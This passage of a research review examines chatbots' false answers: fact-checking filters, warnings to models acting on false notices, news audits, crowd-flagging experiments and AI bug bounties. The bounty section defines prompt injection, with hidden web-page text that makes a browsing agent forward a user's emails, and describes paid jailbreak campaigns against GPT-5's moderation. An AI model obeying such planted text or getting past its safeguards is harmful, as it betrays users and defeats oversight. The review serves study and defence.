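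The table shows the results without and with this check, in percent. The shares of wrong answers and non-answers follow from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined to answer most often. It also removed some right answers from every model. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers for every 19 errors it avoided, so the check is worthwhile for that model if an error does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-5, the threshold is a quarter. Errors on most medical questions easily exceed these thresholds, though errors on trivia questions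 might not.

SimpleQA consists of questions about obscure facts, so error rates in ordinary use should be much lower. The models ran on their default settings, so the table is a poor ranking of them. With fact-checking, each question needs three runs of the model instead of one.

This simple check lowered all four models' scores under exam-style scoring, in which only right answers earn a point. Most popular tests use this kind of scoring, which Kalai and colleagues blame for encouraging models to guess.

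Scoring models on accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often they give wrong answers. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI language models hallucinate due to evaluation incentives research shows*, o4-mini got 24% of the SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the rest. The older model scores higher on accuracy, but if each right answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

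Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state the penalty for errors in the question. If an error costs L points, a model that is right with probability p gains by answering only when

p > L / (1 + L)

This is another form of the rule for acting on an alarm. With a three-point penalty for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Under such rules, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

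Even when told the stakes, all four models scored below zero without the check at penalties of three and nine points, so each would have done better to decline every question. This is a good argument for an external check. The experiment also shows that leaderboards would give companies a reason to leave out safeguards, but not that companies have done so for that reason.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* sets out two explanations for false answers that complement the one based on scoring. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can answer every possible question without error, so some false answers would remain however models are scored. Other researchers attribute false answers to the human raters who help train models, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. If that is an important cause, penalizing wrong guesses won't be enough, since a model may confirm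 a myth the user believes without being uncertain.

### When a warning goes to the model

Instead of withholding a message that may be false, a company can label it. Testing whether readers heed labels requires experiments with people, but models increasingly act on information themselves, for example by paying bills and changing appointments for their users. A company can also warn a model that a message may be false and let it decide what to do.

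In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Some of the false notices asked for passwords or payments, and others gave false times, places or procedures. Each of five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A simulated user then asked the model to do what the notice said, using simulated tools.

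The models acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy, depending on the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for a password or payment but acted on 48% of the other false notices, even though it had given them an average rating of 1.7 out of 7. A fact-checker that only gives the model its verdict may therefore do little to change what the model does.

A short warning about misleading information cut harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models, compared with an unrelated message of the same length. Longer warnings with examples of false notices did no better. The table gives rounded percentages without and with the short warning.

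| Model | Harmful actions | Genuine tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 → 53 | 96 → 78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 → 79 | 99 → 97 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 73 → 52 | 99 → 92 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 → 7 | 89 → 48 |

Gemini was already the safest of the five without the warning. With it, Gemini's harmful actions fell by about three-quarters, but it also failed to do more than half of its legitimate work. The test used equal numbers of false and genuine notices, so it understates the loss in settings where most notices are genuine. If only one notice in 100 were false, the warning would stop about 22 harmful actions by Gemini and about 4,100 genuine tasks among 10,000 notices, or roughly 185 genuine tasks for each harmful action. For Gemma 2 27B, the ratio would be about 33 to one. This might be acceptable if the user only has to confirm the request, but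 an assistant that asks for confirmation on almost half of its tasks saves little time.

A warning is therefore best kept for messages that something else has already marked as suspicious, or for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

The credibility question was itself a safeguard. When Kanaan and colleagues left it out, harmful actions rose by 15 points on average. They also trained the two smallest models, Llama and Gemma, on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones, then tested them on 204 real scams and false claims. With the credibility question, harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% for Llama and from 87% to 16% for Gemma. Llama still completed 97% of genuine requests, but Gemma's completion rate fell from 98% to 84%. Without the question, training reduced harmful actions less, and for Llama the reduction varied a lot between training runs.

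Four of the five models are small or old, no real money was at stake, and the false notices were not adapted to the defence. Some of the false notices about times and places also contained nothing that a model could have checked. The test is better evidence that a warning reduces the amount of legitimate work a model does than of how large the reduction would be for a current assistant.

### Audits of public chatbots

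Laboratory tests measure the effect of one safeguard in isolation. Auditors ask finished chatbots questions and count the bad answers, so their results reflect the combined effect of training, search and any checks the company runs.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published the broadest audit of chatbots' news answers in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure includes missing or misleading sources, which affected 31% of answers, so it does not mean that almost half were false, as many people assumed. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so the raters' employers had an interest in the result, and the chatbots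 have changed since they gave these answers in mid-2025.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has repeatedly audited chatbots since 2024. It sells data to AI companies, including material they can use to avoid false claims, so it benefits when chatbots look unreliable. For each regular audit, it picks ten false claims spreading online, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). It puts each claim to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it.

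Two-thirds of the prompts therefore push the chatbot towards the falsehood, and the last kind tests resistance to misuse more than ordinary accuracy. The results are a poor estimate of how often a typical user gets a false answer. They are more useful for tracking changes over time, although the claims differ between audits.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the chatbots began to search the web, and the share of news questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

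The headline leaves out that correct answers also became more common. Debunks rose from 51% to 65%, assuming every answer either repeated the claim, debunked it or declined. By these figures, the 2024 chatbots were preferable if a false answer does more than about four-fifths as much harm as a correct one does good. That is probably true for propaganda and health scares, so NewsGuard's alarm was reasonable, but the change also gave many people a correct answer where they used to get none.

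NewsGuard has scored refusals differently in different audits. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises an earlier audit of Russian propaganda, in which 245 of 570 responses were debunks and 144 were refusals. NewsGuard counted both as free of misinformation, which gives a pass rate of 68%. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) counted non-answers as failures. Under that rule, the chatbots in the earlier audit would have passed only 43% of the time.

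Results for individual chatbots are less reliable than the averages. The Decoder gives Claude's rate of false answers in August 2025 as 10% and Gemini's as about 17%. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so the difference is three false answers versus five, which could easily be luck. Perplexity's change, from debunking every claim in August 2024 to repeating almost half of them a year later, is too large to be luck.

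The average has since improved. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts it at more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. NPR left out the prompts from would-be propagandists and counted muddled answers as failures, so the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

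Unlike the other audits, NPR's test included a comparison with ordinary web search. The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. Meta AI, for example, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped early would miss this caveat. Microsoft Bing's summaries did worst, and after NPR shared the failed questions with the company, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

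## Experiments on how people use flags and fact-checks

A warning that software attaches to a doubtful answer protects only readers who notice and believe it. Flags also depend on readers, who can report only the errors they recognise. Psychologists have tested many times whether people heed warnings and recognise errors, though nearly always with news headlines rather than chatbot answers.

### Small crowds and professional fact-checkers

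Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether groups of ordinary people can do the work of professional fact-checkers. They used 207 articles that Facebook's software picked out, mostly because they were spreading fast or looked misleading. Three professionals researched every article, while 1,128 Americans from an online job site each rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines.

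The three professionals all gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and on 9% they gave three different ones. Their scores for the articles' accuracy had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The researchers averaged the ratings of crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and compared the results with the professionals' average. A crowd of eight who could see the publisher's name reached a correlation of 0.58, which is statistically indistinguishable from the professionals' 0.62. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66.

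This comparison slightly overstates how well the crowd did, because averaging three professionals' ratings removes some of their individual errors and makes the average easier to agree with than any one of them. If every pair of professionals agreed equally well, a fourth professional's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the other three. By that standard, 22 laypeople come close to matching one professional but fall short. That is still a good result for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article, and ten ratings cost roughly $0.90.

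Given one true article and one that wasn't, a crowd of 26 people rated the true one higher 86% of the time. Crowds did better on articles on which the professionals were unanimous (at least 90%) than on the rest (74% to 78%).

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary users on news as it came out, and its findings were less favourable to crowds. A summary by their research centre, CSMaP's *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time*, concludes that these users could not identify false stories effectively compared with professionals. Timing may explain part of the difference. The laypeople in the Allen experiment gave their ratings in February 2020, at least a few weeks after the articles appeared, so corrections had time to circulate. Crowds are probably more useful for checking long-standing claims, such as myths about diet, than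 for checking new rumours.

### Political bias in what people flag

NewsGuard, which produced several of the chatbot audits, objects to user feedback on principle. In *Why the 'Wisdom of the Crowd' Can't Make Generative AI Safe*, two of its staff, Kane and McCoole (2023), accept that the public can judge an answer about scrambling an egg, but argue that people are unreliable on vaccines or Ukraine because they favour claims that suit their politics. They recommend data made by trained journalists, which NewsGuard sells. Part of the objection is right despite this commercial interest.

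In the Allen experiment, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. But politically balanced crowds agreed with the fact-checkers as well on political articles as on other subjects, and replacing them with crowds of Democrats did not significantly improve agreement. Individual bias therefore does limited damage if the company decides who rates each article.

*Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) examined Birdwatch, a pilot programme in which Twitter users flagged other people's tweets as misleading. The users' party predicted their judgements far better than the content of the tweets did. According to MIT Sloan, professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the flagged tweets, and in 86% of cases at least one of them agreed that the tweet was misleading. Agreement from one professional is weak evidence, because professionals often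 disagree. Still, the result suggests that partisans mostly flagged real faults on the other side and ignored those on their own.

A chatbot company could therefore expect many valid political flags, but too few flags on falsehoods that its most active users like. It could partly correct for this by asking randomly chosen people from both parties to review a sample of answers, including ones nobody had flagged. Allen and colleagues add that such a panel is harder to manipulate than an open reporting button, which an organised group can flood. They also note that American parties are similar in size. Where one group is much larger, a crowd could, on average, endorse a falsehood about a minority.

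### Paying people to judge accurately

In the earlier model of bounties, a reporter's confidence was a fixed input, but money might also make people judge more carefully. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, using 462 Americans and 16 political headlines. Half could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. They averaged 11.0 correct answers, compared with 10.4 for the others, and their bias towards their own party's news was 31% smaller.

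Nearly all of the gain came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Participants believed 38% of these without the bonus and 52% with it, while their judgements of false headlines hardly changed. If bounties work the same way, they will do more to prevent unfounded complaints than to uncover extra errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers offered some people money both for accuracy and for predicting which stories their own party would like. This group told true from false less well than people paid for accuracy alone, so a company should be wary of rewarding flags by how many other users approve of them. Money may not be necessary, since in another experiment a short text about the value of accuracy, with a promise of feedback, had about 60% of the accuracy bonus's effect on belief in the other party's true headlines.

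Partisan bias is harder to reduce with incentives when people haven't seen the claims before. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, turned little-known social science findings into short messages and reversed half of them. In one of their three experiments, participants gained $1.50 for each correct judgement and lost $1.50 for each wrong one. Across the experiments, 66% to 78% of the difference between liberals and conservatives remained despite the incentives. The difference also persisted when participants could avoid any risk by declining to endorse a message. Most participants apparently believed their answers, and a penalty for bad flags won't deter people who sincerely believe their flags are correct.

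*The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* (Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang, 2025) found that giving people the answer helped much more than paying them for correct answers. In the experiment, 662 Americans judged 18 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Some could earn $0.20 for each correct answer, and some could press a button to see the verdict on up to nine claims.

| | Fixed pay | Fixed pay plus bonus |
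|---|---|---|
| No access to verdicts | 53.6% correct | 54.2% correct |
| Access to verdicts | 72.1% correct | 72.5% correct |

The bonus made no significant difference, even when the researchers raised it to a dollar, and it didn't make people press the button more. Those who had the button used it on about 40% of the claims. If they had accepted every verdict they saw and judged the other claims no better than before, they would have scored 72%, almost exactly their actual score. So people trusted the verdicts but learned nothing that helped with the other claims. They were also less likely to check a claim they had already heard, which is a problem because people have usually heard popular myths.

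In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza and colleagues, 2022), participants who could earn a bonus for accuracy spent longer on each post, searched more outside the study's page and judged more accurately. The results on bonuses are not fully consistent, but paying for accuracy seems most promising when extra effort can lead to better evidence.

### One reader and one private answer

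Thousands of people may see the same headline, but a chatbot writes most answers for one person, so a flag on such an answer is a single opinion. Allen and colleagues caution that individuals often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. Without help, participants in the Snopes experiment did barely better than chance. If a reader is right 54% of the time about both true and false claims, and 5% of answers are false, an answer that the reader judges to be false has only a 5.8% chance of being false.

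Real flags are probably better evidence than the Snopes results suggest. The Snopes claims were disputed, while most users flag only what seems clearly wrong to them. A chatbot's user can also know more than a crowd. Programmers can see that the code doesn't run, and tenants can check a summary against their own lease. Flags should be most reliable for answers like these, and least reliable when people ask about medicine or history because they don't know the answer.

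To have a crowd judge private answers, a company would have to show them to other people, which would require users' permission or a dependable way of removing personal details. At $0.90 per answer for a panel of ten, checking ten million answers a day would cost $9 million, while checking a sample of 10,000 would cost $9,000. Long answers would cost more to check than headlines. A sample would show how often the chatbot is wrong and on which subjects, but it would protect very few of the people who received wrong answers.

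People may also submit fewer reports when an automatic fact-checker is available. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes research on X, formerly Twitter, where users can attach corrective notes to posts. Note submissions fell substantially around the time X let people ask Grok about a post. The timing doesn't prove that Grok caused the fall. If it did, losing those notes matters because Grok and Perplexity judged as true 21% to 28% of the posts that users' notes had called misleading.

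### Labels and explanations

*MisinfoEval* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) measured whether warnings change what people believe and whether they change what people do, using an imitation social media feed. Each participant saw five headlines and could like, share or flag them, then could open a pop-up with a verdict on each. Some pop-ups contained only the verdict, while others added a reason or named the verdict's source.

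People often quote a finding from an early draft, *Generative AI in the Era of “Alternative Facts”*, that an explanation from GPT-4 raised correct flagging from 5.46% to 32.97%. In the later version, correct flagging rose from 3.10% to 38.17%. According to the draft, the explanations also discouraged sharing of false headlines, but in the later version sharing roughly doubled. The table shows the later version's rounded percentages from before and after people opened the pop-up.

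| Content of the pop-up | Headlines judged correctly | False headlines flagged | False headlines shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 55 → 79 | 4 → 21 | 5 → 4 |
| Verdict credited to an AI model | 52 → 91 | 3 → 29 | 10 → 17 |
| Verdict credited to human fact-checkers | 56 → 90 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 6 |
| Verdict and the headline's likely intent | 55 → 96 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 0 |
| Verdict and GPT-4's explanation | 52 → 94 | 3 → 38 | 4 → 7 |

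Knowing that a headline is false isn't enough to make people flag it. After a verdict from human fact-checkers, participants judged 90% of headlines correctly but flagged only 4% of the false ones. Even with an explanation from GPT-4, participants left more than 60% of the false headlines unflagged. The researchers suggest that some people shared false headlines to check them with friends. The clicks may also have meant little, since participants had to react to at least three of the five posts and nothing happened to a post they flagged.

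The gains in accuracy are also an upper limit, because the researchers made sure every verdict was correct and collected second judgements only from people who chose to open the pop-up. GPT-4 gave faulty reasons for 24% of the verdicts, so a reader could reach the right conclusion and still learn something false.

In a smaller experiment with 157 people, accuracy was 86% with explanations tailored to the reader's education, politics and other traits, and 77% with general ones. To tailor explanations this way, a company would have to collect or guess its users' race, age and political views, which is a large loss of privacy for a gain of nine percentage points.

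Plain labels performed well in a much larger experiment. Glauser reports that Cameron Martel and a colleague showed true and false headlines to more than 14,000 Americans. Warning labels on the false ones reduced belief in them by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, willingness to share still fell by more than 16%. Again, the labels appeared only on false headlines.

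### When the fact-check is wrong

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested an AI fact-checker without correcting its mistakes. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans and asked whether they believed the headlines or would share them. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people.

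ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave no clear verdict on the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true, called four false, and gave no clear verdict on 13. Overall, its checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and in false headlines by 18 percentage points.

Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by about 13 points compared with people who saw no checks. Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT rated as unsure rose by 9 points. Believing a headline more after an unsure verdict had some basis, because 13 of ChatGPT's 15 unsure verdicts were on true headlines. Readers may similarly take the absence of a warning as a sign that a claim has passed a check.

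These two effects are based on six headlines, so other headlines might give different numbers. Current models with web search should also be unsure far less often than ChatGPT 3.5 was, but people would still believe their remaining false positives. The human fact-checks helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines, by about 16 points, and hardly changed belief in false ones. A chatbot that marked the claims it had confirmed, as well as those it doubted, might therefore help readers more than one that only gave warnings.

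### Warnings given in advance

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a consortium of more than 500 researchers, conducted a meta-analysis of experiments on false content made by AI, covering 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the most consistent remedy was giving people corrective information before they saw the false content. Labels reduced credibility modestly on average, but their effects varied so much that the Panel advises against relying on them alone.

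*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, by two of the Panel's scientists (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), gives examples of such advance information, including short explanations of how AI writes and reminders that it makes errors. This information lowered the credibility of false content by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. That would move a person from the 50th percentile for belief to about where the 33rd to 43rd percentile was before, so many people would still be fooled.

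Lower belief in false content is an improvement only if people still believe true content. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos about how ChatGPT and an image generator can produce political disinformation. Viewers then called more news false, but they were no better at telling which news was false. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may have the same effect. If so, it would cost the company little but make the chatbot's correct answers less useful.

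A label that identifies only a text's origin can be worse than no label. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes an experiment where 433 people rated science posts written in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. Labeling posts as AI-generated made accurate ones seem less credible and false ones seem more credible. The researchers suspect that readers associate machines with objectivity. Chatbot users already know that a machine wrote the answer, so a useful warning has to be about the claim itself.

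Most of the Panel's experiments used fixed passages of text from the United States or Western Europe. Valenzuela and Herasimenka think fixed passages understate the danger, because conversational chatbots appear considerably more persuasive. The effect of a warning at the start of a chat may also fade as the conversation goes on, and an experiment with a single passage can't test that.

### Accuracy reminders in real feeds

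Most of these experiments asked people what they believed or would share. Participants knew they were in an experiment and may share different things in their own feeds.

Lin and Pennycook (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, recorded real behaviour on Facebook. In an experiment with 33 million participants, a team at Facebook's parent company, Meta, replaced a few of the ads users saw with reminders to think about accuracy. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the proportion who did so again in the hour after the first reminder was 2.6% lower than in the control group. The researchers found no significant effect over the full three weeks, with about three reminders per person.

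On Twitter, academics showed people about three reminders a day for at least eight days. They ran three experiments with 75,763 active users who had recently shared links or hashtags of the kind the researchers wanted to reduce. Sharing of such material fell by 3.7% among everyone chosen to receive the reminders. Only about 60% of them saw one, and sharing in that group fell by an estimated 6.3%, which is the figure people usually quote. The reminders had no detectable effect in a fourth experiment, with less active users, or when the researchers pooled all four experiments.

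Survey experiments had found larger effects. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand combined 20 of their own, with 26,863 participants. Such surveys typically find that reminders cut intentions to share false claims by 9% or 10%. The gap is partly because people scroll past advertisements, while survey participants have to read the message. Even the smaller effect may be worth having, because the reminders cost little, restrict nobody and did not noticeably reduce the sharing of other posts.

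The one-hour result from Facebook needs some caution, though. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* reports two campaigns that targeted 967,640 Twitter users with either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one. The researchers found no meaningful change in what people shared, but Twitter's ad delivery system had not kept the groups fully separate, so the test could have missed a real effect. The researchers also found that measuring over one hour, six hours or a day could produce significant results in opposite directions.

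Lessons in spotting manipulation may last longer than reminders. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, found an effect that lasted five months after an Instagram campaign. Such lessons work better for emotional or divisive posts than for a mistake about a drug dose that a chatbot states calmly, because the mistake involves no manipulation to spot.

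Sharing is also a poor measure of the harm a chatbot does. The man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide was poisoned without sharing the advice with anyone. To test whether a warning would protect someone like him, a company could show warnings to a random half of its users and record how many open the cited source or ask a follow-up question before they act.

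## Records of reporting and reward programmes

In the headline experiments, most people who learned that a claim was false still didn't flag it. Companies collect flags mainly through the thumbs-down button under an answer, which is free and open to every user, and through bounties, which in practice mostly go to specialists. They publish little about what either has achieved, but their public rules and price lists show fairly clearly which faults they will pay to hear about.

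### From discovery to payment

OpenAI (2026) lists prompt injection first among the faults it pays for under its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened on March 25, 2026. A prompt injection is text that an outsider plants and an AI system obeys as if it came from the user. For example, a sentence hidden in a web page could make ChatGPT's browsing agent forward a user's emails to a stranger.

The researcher must demonstrate the attack safely. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that any account used as a victim must be a test account the researcher owns. The researcher then submits a form on Bugcrowd, a website that runs bounties for many companies. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports and can pass them to each other.

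The attack must also be reproducible. Because a model's behaviour varies between attempts, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time rather than every time. This threshold excludes flukes, but also some real dangers. An attack that works one time in ten would fail the test, yet if 1,000 people's agents visited a page containing it, it would hijack about 100 of them. An attack that meets the threshold can also fail by chance. If it works exactly half the time and a reviewer tries it ten times, there is a 38% chance of fewer than five successes.

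The rules require that a clear set of steps could fix the reported problem, so that engineers have something they can change if the attack works. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for severe and consistently reproducible faults reported with a recommended fix, and keeps full discretion over the amount, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

A thumbs-down requires far less of both the user and the company. A patient who doubts the advice to avoid fat can press the button in a second. The company doesn't have to reproduce the answer, reply or pay, and the patient will probably never find out whether anything changed.

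### What companies pay for

OpenAI's older programme, the Security Bug Bounty, rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Most were weaknesses in software, such as ways to read another customer's data, so the total is almost no evidence of how many bad answers the public has helped to correct.

The programme's top prize rose from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*) and to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The base reward for an exceptional finding stayed at $100,000, so the extra $72,000 consists entirely of bonuses for good reports and regular reporters. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, which will matter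 more to most reporters.

Typical rewards were much smaller before that. A few days after the safety programme opened, Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found that the security programme had made 417 awards and that its average award over the latest three months was about $591. If that average had held since 2023, OpenAI would have paid about $246,000 in three years, less than one and a half times the new top prize. The safety programme had made two awards, averaging $500.

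Of OpenAI's public programmes, the Safety Bug Bounty comes closest to paying for reports of harmful outputs, but it covers few of them. Its main categories are agents that do something harmful, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways of evading account bans and similar controls, the last two of which mainly protect OpenAI. Getting round the content rules doesn't qualify unless the reporter can demonstrate harm. For example, OpenAI won't pay for reports of rude language or of information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

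OpenAI pays for jailbreaks only in private campaigns. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the programme's biology and chemistry safety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

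Even $50,000 may be modest pay for this work. In Anthropic's latest published test, attackers spent about 1,736 hours without finding a method that got every question answered. If OpenAI's safeguards were equally hard to break, the prize would come to less than $29 per hour of the participants' combined work, and most of them would get little or nothing. Salaried researchers and people building a reputation can accept those odds more easily than someone who needs the money.

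Anthropic's own bounty has also concentrated on universal jailbreaks, with rewards of up to $25,000 in 2025, according to Quinn. Google prefers to pay for attacks on its products and excludes jailbreaks. In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a reward programme for AI flaws that covers theft of data or models, help with phishing, and "rogue actions". The top reward is $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses for report quality and similar factors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

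By then, Google had paid more than $430,000 in bounties for AI flaws over about two years. SecurityWeek reports that Google paid $17 million in bounties of all kinds in 2025 alone, so AI flaws have probably made up only one or two percent of its bounty spending.

### Why an ordinary false answer earns nothing

None of these programmes pays for an ordinary false answer. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists hallucinations among the problems that Google's programme doesn't cover, and Google asks people to report bad content with the buttons inside its products. A 2024 version of OpenAI's security bounty rules excludes issues with the content of answers unless they directly affect security, and such complaints go to a separate, unpaid form. The newer safety programme requires a flaw that an attacker can abuse, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that gives a patient bad advice about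 fat.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on the rest of the industry. The researchers looked for rules on reporting flaws at 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% published rules but offered no money, 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 36% had no channel. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their rules. The table shows how often those rules explicitly accepted or excluded certain problems.

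| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

One company out of 264 accepted reports of hallucinations, and accepting a report doesn't always mean paying for it. Companies may still accept reports of flaws that their rules don't mention. Piao and colleagues found that the coding tool Cursor had fixed AI flaws even though its rules never mentioned them. They also couldn't see the rules of private programmes.

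The companies give several reasons for these exclusions. Google said in SecurityWeek and elsewhere that it didn't believe a reward programme was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". OpenAI said in its 2024 rules that model safety problems aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. Other companies told reporters that the behaviour was expected, had no measurable effect on security or couldn't be reproduced consistently.

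The argument that false outputs can't be fixed one at a time, as software bugs usually can, is partly right. Correcting one wrong birthday doesn't stop a model from inventing another. But OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for reports of universal jailbreaks, which aren't separate bugs either. A company typically responds to one by retraining a classifier.

A better reason is that false answers are too easy to find. GPT-5 got about 1,900 SimpleQA questions wrong in the test by Kalai and colleagues. At $10 per wrong answer, anyone who ran that public list of questions through the model could claim $19,000 without telling OpenAI anything it couldn't have found out itself. At the security programme's average reward, the total would be $1.1 million. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* already deny payment for problems the company knows about, and a company that knows its model makes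 up facts such as birthdays could reject all these claims on the same ground.

A narrower bounty might work. A company could pay for reports of false medical or legal advice that the model gives consistently, that could seriously hurt someone, and that the company didn't already know about. Such errors would easily pass a 50% reproducibility test. Semantic entropy misses these errors, so the reports would complement automatic checks. No programme described here has tried this, and the company would need doctors and lawyers to judge the claims.

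Piao and colleagues also compared the rules with 319 incidents involving these companies in a public database. False or misleading information, discrimination and toxic content together made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on press coverage, which favours incidents that make good stories, so the true mismatch may be smaller. Piao and colleagues argue that companies should at least track these problems through a dedicated channel, but they don't argue that companies should pay for the reports.

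### What the forms ask for

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use for a given fault.

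The forms differ greatly in length. The table shows six of them.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content reports | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Google, AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| Anthropic, security reports | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CISA, a US security agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |

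Asking for more detail on a form makes each report easier to act on but reduces the number of reports. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, because laws vary by place. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A thumbs-down button can avoid some of this trade-off because the company's software already records which model wrote the answer and when, but these reports usually lack an explanation of what was wrong.

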